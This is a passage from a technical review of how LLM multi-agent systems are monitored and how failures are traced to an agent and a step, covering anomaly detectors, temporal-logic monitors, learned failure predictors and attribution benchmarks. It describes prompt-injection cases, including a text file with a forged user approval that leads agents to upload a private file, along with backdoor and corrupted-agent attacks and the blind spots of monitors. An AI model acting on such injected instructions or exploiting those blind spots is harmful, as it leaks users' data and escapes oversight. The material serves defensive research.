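Solomon and colleagues also graded the written explanations out of ten. The average score was 7.5 under an automatic scoring rule and 7.3 from three experts. Under the automatic rule, explanations of direct injection scored highest and those of bias lowest, but the reverse was true of the experts' scores. Up to three of the ten automatic points were for stating both a classification and a predicted root cause. An explanation could probably earn some of those points even if it named the wrong agent, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation was true.

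### Graphs of agents and messages

LumiMAS's autoencoders process a run as a sequence, with no explicit record of which agent wrote to which. A graph can include these connections, and *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses one to study groups of agents that discuss the same question over several rounds. Each node represents one agent in one round and contains an embedding of its reply. Each edge represents a message from one round to the next.

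GUARDIAN first mixes each agent's embedding with those of its neighbours, then combines the results across rounds. One decoder tries to rebuild the replies' embeddings and another tries to rebuild the edges. The training loss for reconstruction is

L = αL_att + (1 − α)L_stru

where L_att is the error in the embeddings, L_stru is the error in the edges, and α sets the balance. The edge decoder works from codes that also depend on the text, so an ordinary connection can have a high error if the two agents' replies fit together badly. A further term in the loss penalises the network for keeping information that doesn't help to predict the outcome of the discussion.

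GUARDIAN trains on earlier rounds of a discussion and keeps adjusting as the discussion continues, so it needs no separate collection of normal runs. It gives each agent an anomaly score and removes the one with the highest score before the next round. In one example, four agents disagree about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removes an agent that an attacker had corrupted, then another that had hallucinated, and the remaining two agree on the correct answer. It provides a graph showing which agents had high scores and how their messages spread. The graph can identify an agent and a round, but somebody still has to read the replies to find the mistake.

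Zhou and colleagues tested groups of four agents on general knowledge, mathematics and fact checking, with 100 randomly chosen questions from each dataset and three repetitions. They report an average detection rate above 80%, with a peak of 94.74%. When an attacker corrupted one of four GPT-4o agents, the group answered 72.1% of the mathematics questions correctly with GUARDIAN and 45.2% with ordinary debate. It scored 70.3% with DyLAN, another method of organising agents, which Zhou and colleagues class as having no defence, so most of the improvement over ordinary debate didn't require an anomaly detector. GUARDIAN's advantage over DyLAN was larger with the older GPT-3.5 model, at 52.2% against 43.6%.

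GUARDIAN's accuracy on mathematics questions with GPT-3.5 fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, although Zhou and colleagues say that performance stays consistent as groups grow. A simpler version that ignored earlier rounds improved from 49.3% to 53.2%. At least in this test, using earlier rounds seems to have become a disadvantage in larger groups.

Before a run, *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph of every permitted interaction, including tools as well as agents. During the run, it adds the messages and tool calls that occur. Language models trained to recognise unsafe content then check the nodes and edges. A node might be abnormal because an agent used a tool outside its role, and an edge might be abnormal because a message contained hidden instructions.

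Some attacks consist of steps that look harmless individually, so SentinelAgent also compares whole paths with a library of risky ones. When a path matches, it rechecks the path's nodes and edges with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person. The explanation is a path that shows where the attack entered, which agents passed it on and what it finally caused. This is closer than a score to what the newsroom's editor wants, but it does not prove that the attack would have been stopped if an agent on the path had acted differently.

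He and colleagues evaluated SentinelAgent in two case studies. In the first, an attacker sends an email asking an automated assistant to forward a link. One agent classifies the email as low priority, and another forwards it to the address the attacker chose. In the second, a user asks Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system, to open a text file. The file contains a claim that running a script is the only way to see its contents, along with a forged conversation in which the user approves. The agents run the script, which uploads a private file to an outside server. A trace that linked each message to its sender would show that the user never gave that approval.

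SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both studies, but He and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. Tests on two systems, using attacks the researchers prepared, show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would miss an attack or interrupt harmless work.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also applies anomaly detection to graphs of agents. Its detector works at two levels and is designed to identify anomalies and explain its decisions.

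### Do failures look abnormal?

A silent failure produces no error message and may leave the number and order of steps unchanged, which makes it harder to detect. In the direct attacks on the CrewAI travel planner, the combined detector caught every attack that forced invalid output but only 64% of the backdoor attacks, with the same false-alarm rate of 24%. Solomon and colleagues also tested LogBERT, an older detector that learns the usual order of events in a log. It was 95.9% accurate on indirect injection but only 50.5% accurate on the backdoor, about the same as guessing.

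Bad checks are also hard to detect. Solomon and colleagues say that LumiMAS does not focus on failures of task verification, the category in the MAST taxonomy that includes the checker's mistake. LumiMAS may detect these failures indirectly if they change the time or tokens an agent uses, but the checker's wrong approval changed neither.

A fault can also look normal because it is common. Suppose a detector has one feature, which equals 1 in runs where the researcher misreads a unit and 0 in all others, and it can learn only one value to reconstruct every run. The mean squared error is smallest when that value equals p, the share of training runs with the fault. A faulty run then has an error of (1 − p)² and a sound run has an error of p². If 5% of the training runs contain the fault, these errors are 0.9025 and 0.0025, so the fault is easy to detect. At 50% the errors are equal. At 60% the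 sound runs have the larger error, 0.36 against 0.16, and the detector would flag them first. A real autoencoder can learn several patterns, so it would more likely reconstruct both kinds of run well and flag neither.

Solomon and colleagues limited this problem by simulating normal runs for training. A working newsroom would have to check its stored runs first, and might well include the bus article because nobody had noticed the error. Solomon and colleagues give a related explanation for the weak results on bias, suggesting that bias may come from the data that trained the underlying model, in which case biased and unbiased runs would look alike. This doesn't hold for every model, though. With o3-mini, the execution features identified biased runs with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o mini.

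A detector can also flag a harmless run because it is unfamiliar. When Solomon and colleagues gave the travel planner a weather-checking tool that was absent from the training runs, false alarms rose from 25% to 89% of normal runs. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised them only to 27%.

Solomon and colleagues reply that an operator can retrain the detector after a major change. Training takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting the data could take far longer. A newsroom that produced forty articles a day would need about fifty days to record as many normal runs as LumiMAS had for each application. The newsroom could simulate runs more quickly, but the simulations would have to resemble its real work.

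He et al. considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as an attack, but concluded that this would cause too many false positives. SentinelAgent instead uses the agents' permissions and known weaknesses to predict a list of dangerous paths, which security experts review. This should produce fewer alarms about new but harmless paths, but the list may omit an unfamiliar attack. In the email study, the attacks followed the same paths as legitimate work, so SentinelAgent had to identify them from the content of the messages and the details of the tool calls.

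Detectors that compare agents with one another have trouble when most of them make the same mistake. Suppose three researchers report 42 million passengers and a fourth correctly reports 4.2 million. The average is 32.55 million, which is 28.35 million from the correct answer but only 9.45 million from the wrong one. A detector that scored agents by their distance from the average would remove the only correct agent. GUARDIAN's scoring is more sophisticated, but it also learns what is normal from the discussion itself.

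Zhou and colleagues didn't test this case directly, because the attacker in their experiment corrupted only one agent in four, but their fact-checking results suggest that it could matter. With no attacker present, GPT-4o agents using GUARDIAN still answered 58.2% of the questions incorrectly. Every agent may have made the same mistake on some of these questions, and removing the most unusual agent cannot correct a shared error. Adding more researchers that run on the same model might not help the newsroom either, if that model tends to misread the table. But if a rule required the checker to open the original table, a monitor could check whether it had done so, however many other runs contained the same mistake.

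## Can a monitor check rules or predict failure before the run ends?

A monitor can check a rule, such as the one about opening the original table, only if somebody has thought of it first. Other monitors need no rules, because they learn from labelled runs to recognise a failing run before it ends.

### Checking a rule against the run so far

Runtime verification needs a rule precise enough for a program to check. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". Let p mean that the writer publishes a figure, and c that the checker confirms it. The rule that the writer must not publish a figure before the checker has confirmed it is then

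(¬p U c) ∨ G ¬p

The first half covers runs in which the writer does not publish the figure until the checker confirms it. Runs in which the writer never publishes it also obey the rule, and the second half covers those.

LTL describes runs that go on forever, but a monitor has seen only the events up to now. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), handle this by giving the monitor three possible verdicts:

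| Verdict | When the monitor gives it |
|---|---|
| True | The rule holds however the run continues |
| False | The rule fails however the run continues |
| Inconclusive, or not yet known | Some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it |

In the newsroom, the verdict is inconclusive during the writer's request, the researcher's search and the message to the checker, because the writer could still either wait or publish too early. It becomes true if the checker confirms the figure before the writer publishes, and false if the writer publishes first. Neither verdict can change afterwards, so the monitor only has to store which of the three states it is in. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that builds the smallest possible deterministic monitor of this kind from an LTL rule. The monitor reaches a final verdict as early as possible.

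In the bus article's run, the verdict would have become true when the checker approved 42 million, because this rule doesn't cover how the checker decides. The stricter rule, that the checker must open the table before approving, would have become false at the same moment, early enough to stop publication. The editor would also know which agent had broken which requirement. But if the checker had opened the table and also misread it, both rules would have held and the article would still have been wrong.

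The definition of c also matters, because the bus article might mention a fare as well as a passenger number. If c means that the checker has confirmed any figure, confirming the fare satisfies the rule permanently, and the writer can then publish an unconfirmed passenger number. The monitor therefore needs a separate copy of the rule for each figure, and the trace has to show which figure each approval refers to.

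### Rules that a finite run cannot settle

Whether a monitor can reach a final verdict during a run depends on the form of the rule:

| Rule | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
|---|---|---|
| The writer publishes no figure before the checker confirms it | Yes | Yes |
| The researcher never edits the archive | No | Yes |
| The editor eventually receives a draft | Yes | No |
| Every request eventually receives a reply | No | No |
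| Every request receives a reply within ten minutes | No | Yes |

A single edit to the archive breaks the second rule, but no number of harmless steps can prove that the researcher will never make one. The third rule is satisfied once a draft arrives, but the monitor can't report a violation before then because a draft could still come later. The fourth can't be confirmed or found broken during a run, because a missing reply may still come and the next request might not receive one. Adding a ten-minute deadline lets the monitor report a violation when a reply is late, but it still can't confirm that every future request will be answered. TLTL, which appears in the title of Bauer and colleagues' article, is a timed version of LTL for rules with deadlines like this.

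Once a run has ended, nothing more can happen, so the monitor can settle all five rules. For a system that never stops, another version of the logic splits the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". If every request so far has received a reply, the fourth rule is presumably true. Unlike a final verdict, a presumed one can change with the next event.

### When the monitor cannot see every action

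Suppose the newsroom's monitor records messages but not tool calls. A run in which the checker opened the table would then look the same as one in which it didn't. The monitor can still use the three verdicts if it considers every complete run that fits its records and reports a violation only if all of those runs contain one. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) proposes diagnostic contracts that borrow the three verdicts in this way. Waiting can help with an inconclusive verdict if something hasn't happened yet, but not if the monitor didn't see what happened.

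Before language-model agents existed, researchers in normative multi-agent systems studied when a monitor can detect norm violations from the actions it observes. A norm is a rule that agents can break. Han reports that *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) analysed how monitors relate to the norms they check. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (2014), Alechina, Dastani and Logan looked for the best approximation of a norm that a monitor with limited observation can check.

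In an invented example of approximation, the checker makes 100 approvals and opens the table before 80 of them. The monitor can see which websites the checker contacts, but not which pages it reads. One substitute rule requires the checker to contact the statistics office's website before approving. If the checker visited that site for some other reason before 8 of the 20 unchecked approvals, the monitor flags the other 12, all real violations, and misses those 8. A second substitute rule requires each approval to quote the relevant row of the table. If the checker quotes the row in 70 of the 80 proper approvals and never invents one, the monitor flags all 20 violations and 10 proper approvals. The editor might choose the first rule to discipline a human checker, and the second to decide which articles need another look.

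Model-based diagnosis uses partial observations to infer which components have failed, even when nobody observed the fault. Han cites *Primary and Secondary Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Plan Execution* (de Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, 2009) and a survey, *Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022), as work of this kind. Usually, an engineer first describes how each component behaves when it works. A diagnosis is then a set of components whose failure would make that description consistent with the observations.

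For the newsroom, the description might have three parts. A working researcher reports the figure in the table. A working checker, which can approve or reject a figure but not alter it, approves only figures that match the table. A working writer publishes the figure that the checker approved. Suppose the editor knows only that the table gives 4.2 million and the article 42 million. Either the writer failed alone, or the researcher and the checker both failed. Neither diagnosis includes a failure that isn't needed to explain the error. If the editor then finds an approval for 42 million, the first diagnosis no longer fits.

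A temporal rule about the checker would have pointed only to the checker. The diagnosis also includes the researcher, and it shows the editor which record to look for next. However, diagnosis requires a description of correct work for every agent. This is easy to write for an agent that copies a figure from a table, but much harder for one that plans software or judges whether a source is reliable.

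### Rules that a language model writes

A language model can propose the rules if nobody has time to write them. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives two kinds of constraint. Global constraints come from the tool definitions and the organisation's written policy, if there is one. Dynamic constraints come from the task and the steps taken so far, so they can refer to a particular result that a tool returned.

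Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies to a step, and an assertion, which the step satisfies or violates. In one example, an agent retrieves a shop's product data and tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The guard selects that step, and the assertion counts the options in the data and compares the total with the agent's answer. A similar constraint on the bus article would multiply the table's 42 by its unit and compare the product with the researcher's 42 million. Ordinary code can check constraints like these. For less exact requirements, such as whether an action fits the policy, AgentRx uses a language model to judge, so the verdict lacks the certainty of a formal rule.

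AgentRx logs the violations and their evidence. A language-model judge reads this log along with the task and the whole run, then names the first failure from which the run did not recover and assigns it to one of nine categories. One category, the misinterpretation of a tool's output, fits the researcher's mistake better than anything in the MAST taxonomy. Human annotators chose this category for about a third of the failures in three of the four groups of runs they labelled, and for a fifth in the other.

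Barke and colleagues tested the method on 170 failed runs, with GPT-5 as the default model. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the judge named the same step as the annotators:

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail customer service with one agent | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, incidents in cloud services | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
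| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Runs from two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Over all 170 runs, this amounts to about 55% instead of 49%. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75%, but that figure is relative and compares AgentRx with an earlier attribution method rather than with the same judge used alone. On the long runs of Magentic-One, the gain is within the variation between repeated tests, although the violations still reduced the judge's average distance from the correct step from 22.5 steps to 14.9.

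A real violation can still point to the wrong cause. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Much later, a safety filter blocked a step, and AgentRx identified the filter as the cause of the failure. In a Flash run, a database endpoint failed, but most of the logged violations concerned the agent's choice of query. The judge can reject violations in the log, and an optional stage removes constraints that are probably mistaken, but someone still has to decide whether a violation mattered.

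AgentRx would not have warned the editor in time, because it starts from a run that has already failed. Part of it could work during a run, since it can write the constraints for each step using only what came before. But writing constraints is the most expensive part. Judging a run without constraints cost $0.05, while a cheaper version of AgentRx that writes all the constraints at once cost $0.18, about 81% of which went to writing them. The test set also contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure how often generated constraints would interrupt good work.

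### AgentForesight

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to judge a run at every step, using only the steps so far. The model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent and gives a short reason.

The training collection, AFTraj-2K, has 1,158 safe and 1,114 unsafe runs from mathematics, coding, and information-search tasks. The researchers made many of the unsafe runs by inserting an error at a chosen step of a safe run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Because the original run had succeeded, undoing the error would probably rescue the new one. For runs that failed naturally, GPT-5.4 proposed the decisive error step, then checked each proposal three times. At least two checks had to accept the proposal on every criterion. Nobody reran these runs with the step corrected to confirm that it caused the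 failure. Natural failures make up most of the unsafe runs in the search tasks, while most of the unsafe mathematics and coding runs contain inserted errors.

Training starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and has two stages. The first uses pairs of partial runs that differ only in whether they include the decisive error, and teaches the model to continue on one and raise an alarm on the other. The second is reinforcement learning. The model earns a reward for naming the right agent and a step close to the labelled one, and the part for the step is

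exp(−(k̂ − k*)² / 2σ²)

where k̂ is the step the model names, k* is the labelled step and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. If σ were 1, an alarm one step off would earn 0.61 of this part, and an alarm two steps off 0.14.

On 332 runs kept out of training, AgentForesight identified the exact step in 59.5% of the unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 4 of the 169 safe ones, or 2.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, identified the exact step in 54.0% of the unsafe runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of the safe ones. The main benefit of the special training is therefore fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that AgentForesight raised an alarm in about 129 of the 163 unsafe runs and missed the other 34.

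If only 50 of the newsroom's next 1,000 articles were going to fail and the rates stayed the same, AgentForesight would raise about 40 correct alarms and 23 false ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise about 410 false ones.

The newsroom's false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 2.4%. A run counted as safe only if it reached the right answer without tool errors and a language model judged every step consistent with its goal. Ordinary successful runs contain mistakes that the agents later correct. Three of the four false alarms came from mathematics runs with such corrected mistakes. In one, a checking agent briefly reported that an answer was wrong, then redid the calculation and confirmed the answer. A newsroom checker that caught and fixed an error might set off the same alarm.

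AgentForesight is meant to detect the decisive error after an agent makes it but before the run ends. When it raised an alarm, the step it identified was on average 0.59 steps from the labelled error, in runs averaging 11.5 steps. This doesn't directly measure the delay between error and alarm, because AgentForesight can raise an alarm at a later step than the one it identifies. Each judgement takes about a second on a high-end graphics processor, so the monitor should add little delay.

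Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentForesight on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs. They report that it identified the right step in 57.7% of cases, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But the two percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They fit 15 correct out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that the score leaves out runs in which a model raised no alarm. If so, AgentForesight was more accurate when it raised an alarm, but it found no more errors than GPT-4.1.

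### Dream2Discern

*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a run will fail but doesn't identify an agent, a step or a reason. It is a later system than AgentForesight and shares three authors with it. At each step before the last, the model gives the partial run a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a threshold counts as a predicted failure.

The training label is the final outcome of the run, which is easier to obtain than a step label. But the researchers still used step labels to choose their examples, because they included a partial run from a failed run only if it ended at or after the decisive error. The model takes at most 2,048 tokens, so a longer record is cut to its first 256 and last 1,792. In a long newsroom run, this could remove the line that gives the table's unit before the writer publishes.

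The system's name comes from the two steps that its training repeats. In the "dream" step, the program looks for a small temporary change to the model's weights that makes its predictions worse on a batch of examples. In the "discern" step, it trains the model to predict the right outcomes in spite of that change. If Θ stands for the weights in training, V for the temporary change and L for the prediction error, the aim is roughly

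min over Θ of max over small V of L(Θ, V)

The "dream" step produces harder examples without new runs, but it made little difference to accuracy on AFTraj-2K. In a comparison with one random seed, the larger of the two main versions reached 91.6% with the step and 90.1% without it, while the smaller version did slightly worse with it.

A monitor that judges a run repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an 11-step run is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. Dream2Discern sets its thresholds using the most alarming score from each of a set of successful runs, aiming to flag about 5% of such runs in total. But these runs come from the training data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the 5% is not a guarantee.

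The larger version classified 91.5% of the AFTraj-2K test runs correctly, averaged over three training runs. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the failures, it would also flag 32% of the successful runs. On StepShield, a collection of runs in which some agents broke a policy, its accuracy was 87.5%, and its false-alarm rate at the same 95% detection rate was 53%.

To measure how early the warnings came, the researchers used time-weighted accuracy:

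TWA = ½ (E + N)

E is the average share of a failed run that remained when the first alarm sounded, counting a missed failure as zero. N is the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm has E = 0 and N = 1, so it scores 50%. Dream2Discern scored 73.5% on AFTraj-2K. If it flagged the intended 5% of successful runs, about half of a failed run remained, on average, at the first alarm. On StepShield it scored 55.7%, not much above the 50% for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

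In the same tests, AgentForesight classified 77.1% of the AFTraj-2K runs correctly, compared with about 89% implied by its original results. The retest gave it only 2,048 tokens of each run, while its training allowed up to 8,192, which may explain some of the difference. None of these papers reports an independent comparison of the two systems.

Both systems judged recorded runs, and nobody stopped or changed a run in response to an alarm. In one Dream2Discern experiment, a language model replaced one action in each of 128 recorded runs, and the agents carried on from there. Among the checked continuations of runs that had originally failed, 85.7% succeeded. This suggests that many failing runs can still be rescued. However, Dream2Discern reports no continuations with the action left unchanged, so some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

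### What a warning explains

When an agent breaks a temporal rule, the editor learns which requirement it broke and at which event. The article may still be correct. If the researcher reads 95 out of 100 tables correctly, 95 of the 100 figures will be correct even if the checker approves them all without opening a table. A rule about tables also won't catch a misspelt name or a date from the wrong year, which need their own rules.

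Dream2Discern can react to mistakes that no written rule covers, and its score predicts failure directly. But an editor can't tell from a score of 0.9 whether to suspect the table, the checker or the draft. The range of mistakes Dream2Discern can detect also depends on its training examples, and it needed separate training for each benchmark.

AgentForesight gives the editor more information because it names an agent and a step. Its written reason is less reliable, because training rewarded naming the right agent and a nearby step but only required the reason to pass a basic check of its format and its grounding in the run. The editor should treat the reason as a suggestion about where to look.

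The newsroom could use both kinds of monitor, since their mistakes have different consequences. A rule suits an irreversible action, such as sending money, because the monitor can block the action until the required check is done. A prediction can trigger a quick extra check. If a high score made the checker reopen the original table, a false alarm would take a little time but wouldn't stop an article. If the error rates were the same as on AFTraj-2K, a threshold that catches 95% of failures would trigger about 48 useful checks and 304 unnecessary ones for 1,000 articles with 50 failures. Even the useful checks would prevent a failure only if the checker then read the table correctly.

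## How well can a monitor name the agent and step that caused a failure?

Rules and predictions will miss some wrong articles. After one appears, the editor needs to know which agent to repair and where in the run to look. In most research on this problem, a program has to name a single agent and a single step, so researchers must define which step counts as the cause.

### The decisive error step

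Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that much later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were and let the later steps adjust. If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

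Several mistakes in one run can meet this condition. The decisive error step is the earliest of them, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

The bus article's run, cut down to four steps, gives this result:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it save the article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer | Asks for passenger numbers | There is no mistake to correct |
| 2 | Researcher | Misreads the table and reports 42 million | Yes |
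| 3 | Checker | Compares the figure with the notes and approves it | Yes, if the researcher then sends the right figure |
| 4 | Writer | Publishes the approved figure | There is no mistake to correct |

Steps 2 and 3 both qualify, so the decisive error is the researcher's at step 2.

Which mistake counts as decisive depends heavily on how the later steps change once it is corrected. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, the later steps change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, even a harmless one. If the writer had misspelt "passenger" in its request, correcting the spelling and every later mistake would produce a correct article. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, avoid this by letting the same agents carry on from the corrected step in their usual way. Fixing the spelling then doesn't save the article,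 because the researcher still misreads the table. But the agents' behaviour involves chance, and this definition has no rule for a correction that saves the article in seven reruns out of ten.

A failure may also have no step that qualifies. If the article gets both the passenger number and the fare wrong, correcting only one still leaves the article wrong. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

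*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. When the researcher reports 42 million, the checker can still catch the error. Failure becomes unavoidable when the checker approves the figure, so the checker is responsible. Strictly speaking, the writer could still open the table on its own initiative, so the paper also considers roles. If an agent has the explicit job of catching errors and misses one, the paper attributes the failure to that agent. The two definitions therefore assign the same failure to different agents.

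### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each question, produced 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from the remaining system, Magentic-One, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require web searches and other tools.

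Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, an expert named one agent, one step and a reason, and marked the label if it seemed doubtful. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as doubtful. The experts then discussed these cases, some of which they initially disagreed about, until everyone agreed. Each expert also reviewed another's labels to check that they had all applied the same standards. The three spent 84 hours on this in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

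The formal definition selects the earliest decisive mistake, but when several agents had made mistakes, the experts were told to choose the agent whose mistake was most serious. An expert who thought it worse to approve a figure unchecked than to misread a unit would have chosen the newsroom's checker. The experts also had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Their labels are careful judgements about what a correction would have done, but nobody tested them by correcting the steps and rerunning the systems.

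Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of asking a language model for the answer:

- **Whole log:** the model reads the entire run and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the run one step at a time and stops at the first step that it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

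The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o. Each figure is the average of four tests, covering both kinds of system, each with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The best scores, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. The whole-log method was worse than guessing at naming the step, and the step-by-step method was only slightly better than guessing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole conversation to compare agents but has trouble finding one detail in a long text.

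A hybrid method, tested on the Magentic-One runs, combined the two. The model read the whole log to choose the agent at fault, then went through only that agent's steps. It named the right agent in 57.0% of runs and the right step in 12.3%, but it read almost nine times as many tokens as the whole-log method.

On runs of more than 90 steps, the step accuracy of all three methods fell almost to zero. Finding the approximate step was easier. On the Magentic-One runs, the whole-log method named a step within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures. An editor could use such totals to decide which agent to improve first, even though many individual verdicts would be wrong.

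### Scores since 2025

Scores on later tests are higher, partly because those tests give the diagnoser more information. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In the bus article's run, such a log might show the researcher's message with 42 million but not the table, so a diagnoser would have no reason to suspect the figure. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers can't reliably attribute the failure from these logs.

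The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs with complete inputs, the agents' settings and the system's code. CaptainAgent teams produced 85 of them and Magentic-One produced 91. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose parts count as separate components, so a fifth of the benchmark has no failures between agents.

The best method that only read the records was a language-model agent that could look up individual steps. Using GPT-4o and with access to the correct answer, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. A later paper, *ReCast* (2026), counts an average of 25.1 candidate steps per run in 175 of the multi-agent runs, and a random guess at the step in a run of that length would be right about 4% of the time.

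Chen and colleagues then removed the inputs and settings, leaving roughly what Who&When provides. Accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step, close to the 2025 results. They report that full traces improve step accuracy by 76%, which is the relative gain from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison by showing a model different records of the same run while keeping the correct label fixed.

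Even with full records, early mistakes were hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the diagnoser found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues think this is because a bad plan may have no visible effect until a later step fails. The researcher's misreading would be hard to find for the same reason.

Xia and colleagues trained the diagnoser instead of giving it more information. Their method, AgentLocate, uses a language model called the judge to name an agent and a step. Three evaluators, which run on the same model with differently worded instructions, review the answer. Each proposes its own agent and step, with a confidence between 0 and 1. AgentLocate adds up the confidences for each proposal and chooses the one with the highest total. If two evaluators named a checker agent at the same step with confidences of 0.4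 and 0.5, and the third named a researcher agent with 0.95, AgentLocate would choose the researcher, because 0.95 exceeds the checker's total of 0.9. AgentLocate then trains the judge on these reviews, and the trained judge works without the evaluators.

DCFA requires no training. It prompts a language model to map how the steps depend on one another, then to estimate how the outcome would change if particular steps were corrected. The table below compares these results with the earlier ones. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for CaptainAgent teams and the second for Magentic-One.

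| Method | Test runs | Correct answer given? | Model | Agent (%) | Step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log (2025) | Who&When | Yes | GPT-4o | 54.3 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 5.3 |
| Step by step (2025) | Who&When | Yes | GPT-4o | 35.2 / 34.5 | 25.5 / 7.0 |
| Agent that looks up steps | TraceElephant, with full inputs | Yes | GPT-4o | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| AgentLocate, whole log | Part of Who&When | No | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on half of Who&When | 69.0 / 62.5 | 38.1 / 16.7 |
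| DCFA | Who&When | Yes | Average of six models | Not reported | 44.8 / 20.7 |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the runs, inputs and models differ. TraceElephant also uses a different labeling rule for agents that are supposed to catch errors. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. With the same six models, the step-by-step method averaged 27.7% on the CaptainAgent teams and 13.5% on Magentic-One, and DCFA scored about 17 and 7 points higher.

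A newer model doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In the DCFA tests, GPT-5 with the old whole-log method found the step that caused the failure in 15.9% of the CaptainAgent runs and 3.4% of the Magentic-One runs, similar to GPT-4o's results in 2025. None of the models in the table came out in 2026, so current ones may do better.

AgentLocate's scores are the least certain. They are all multiples of 1/42 for the CaptainAgent teams and 1/24 for Magentic-One, which suggests that the tests used only 42 and 24 runs. If so, 38.1% means 16 correct answers out of 42, and the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 53%. When the judge read the Magentic-One runs step by step instead of all at once, its step accuracy rose from 16.7% to 37.5%, or from four runs to nine. The training runs also included failures by Magentic-One, so the judge could have learned which of its agents usually fail. A newsroom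 would need its own labelled failures to get the same benefit.

Xia and colleagues also found that when the methods blamed the wrong agent in the CaptainAgent teams, it was often one whose job was to verify the others' work. Verifiers act late in a run, when an earlier mistake first becomes visible, so a diagnoser can mistake the symptom for the cause. But verifiers were also among the most common true sources of failure, so an editor can't ignore verdicts against them.

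### Spectrum analysis

The methods so far usually examine one failed run, while spectrum analysis compares that run with other attempts at the same task. Engineers have long used it to find faults in ordinary software by looking for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. FAMAS, a system presented in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), adapts spectrum analysis to agents.

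FAMAS reruns the failed task several times from the start. A language model divides each log into short sections and lists the agents, actions and resulting states. Agents can describe the same action in different words, so the model also groups equivalent entries. FAMAS can then count how often each action occurs in failed and successful runs.

One standard score for this kind of count is the Ochiai formula:

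S = f / √(F × (f + s))

F is the number of failed runs, f the number of failed runs that contain the action, and s the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the newsroom produces the bus article ten times, and six attempts fail:

| Action | Failed runs (of 6) | Successful runs (of 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher reads the unit as a million | 5 | 0 | 0.91 |
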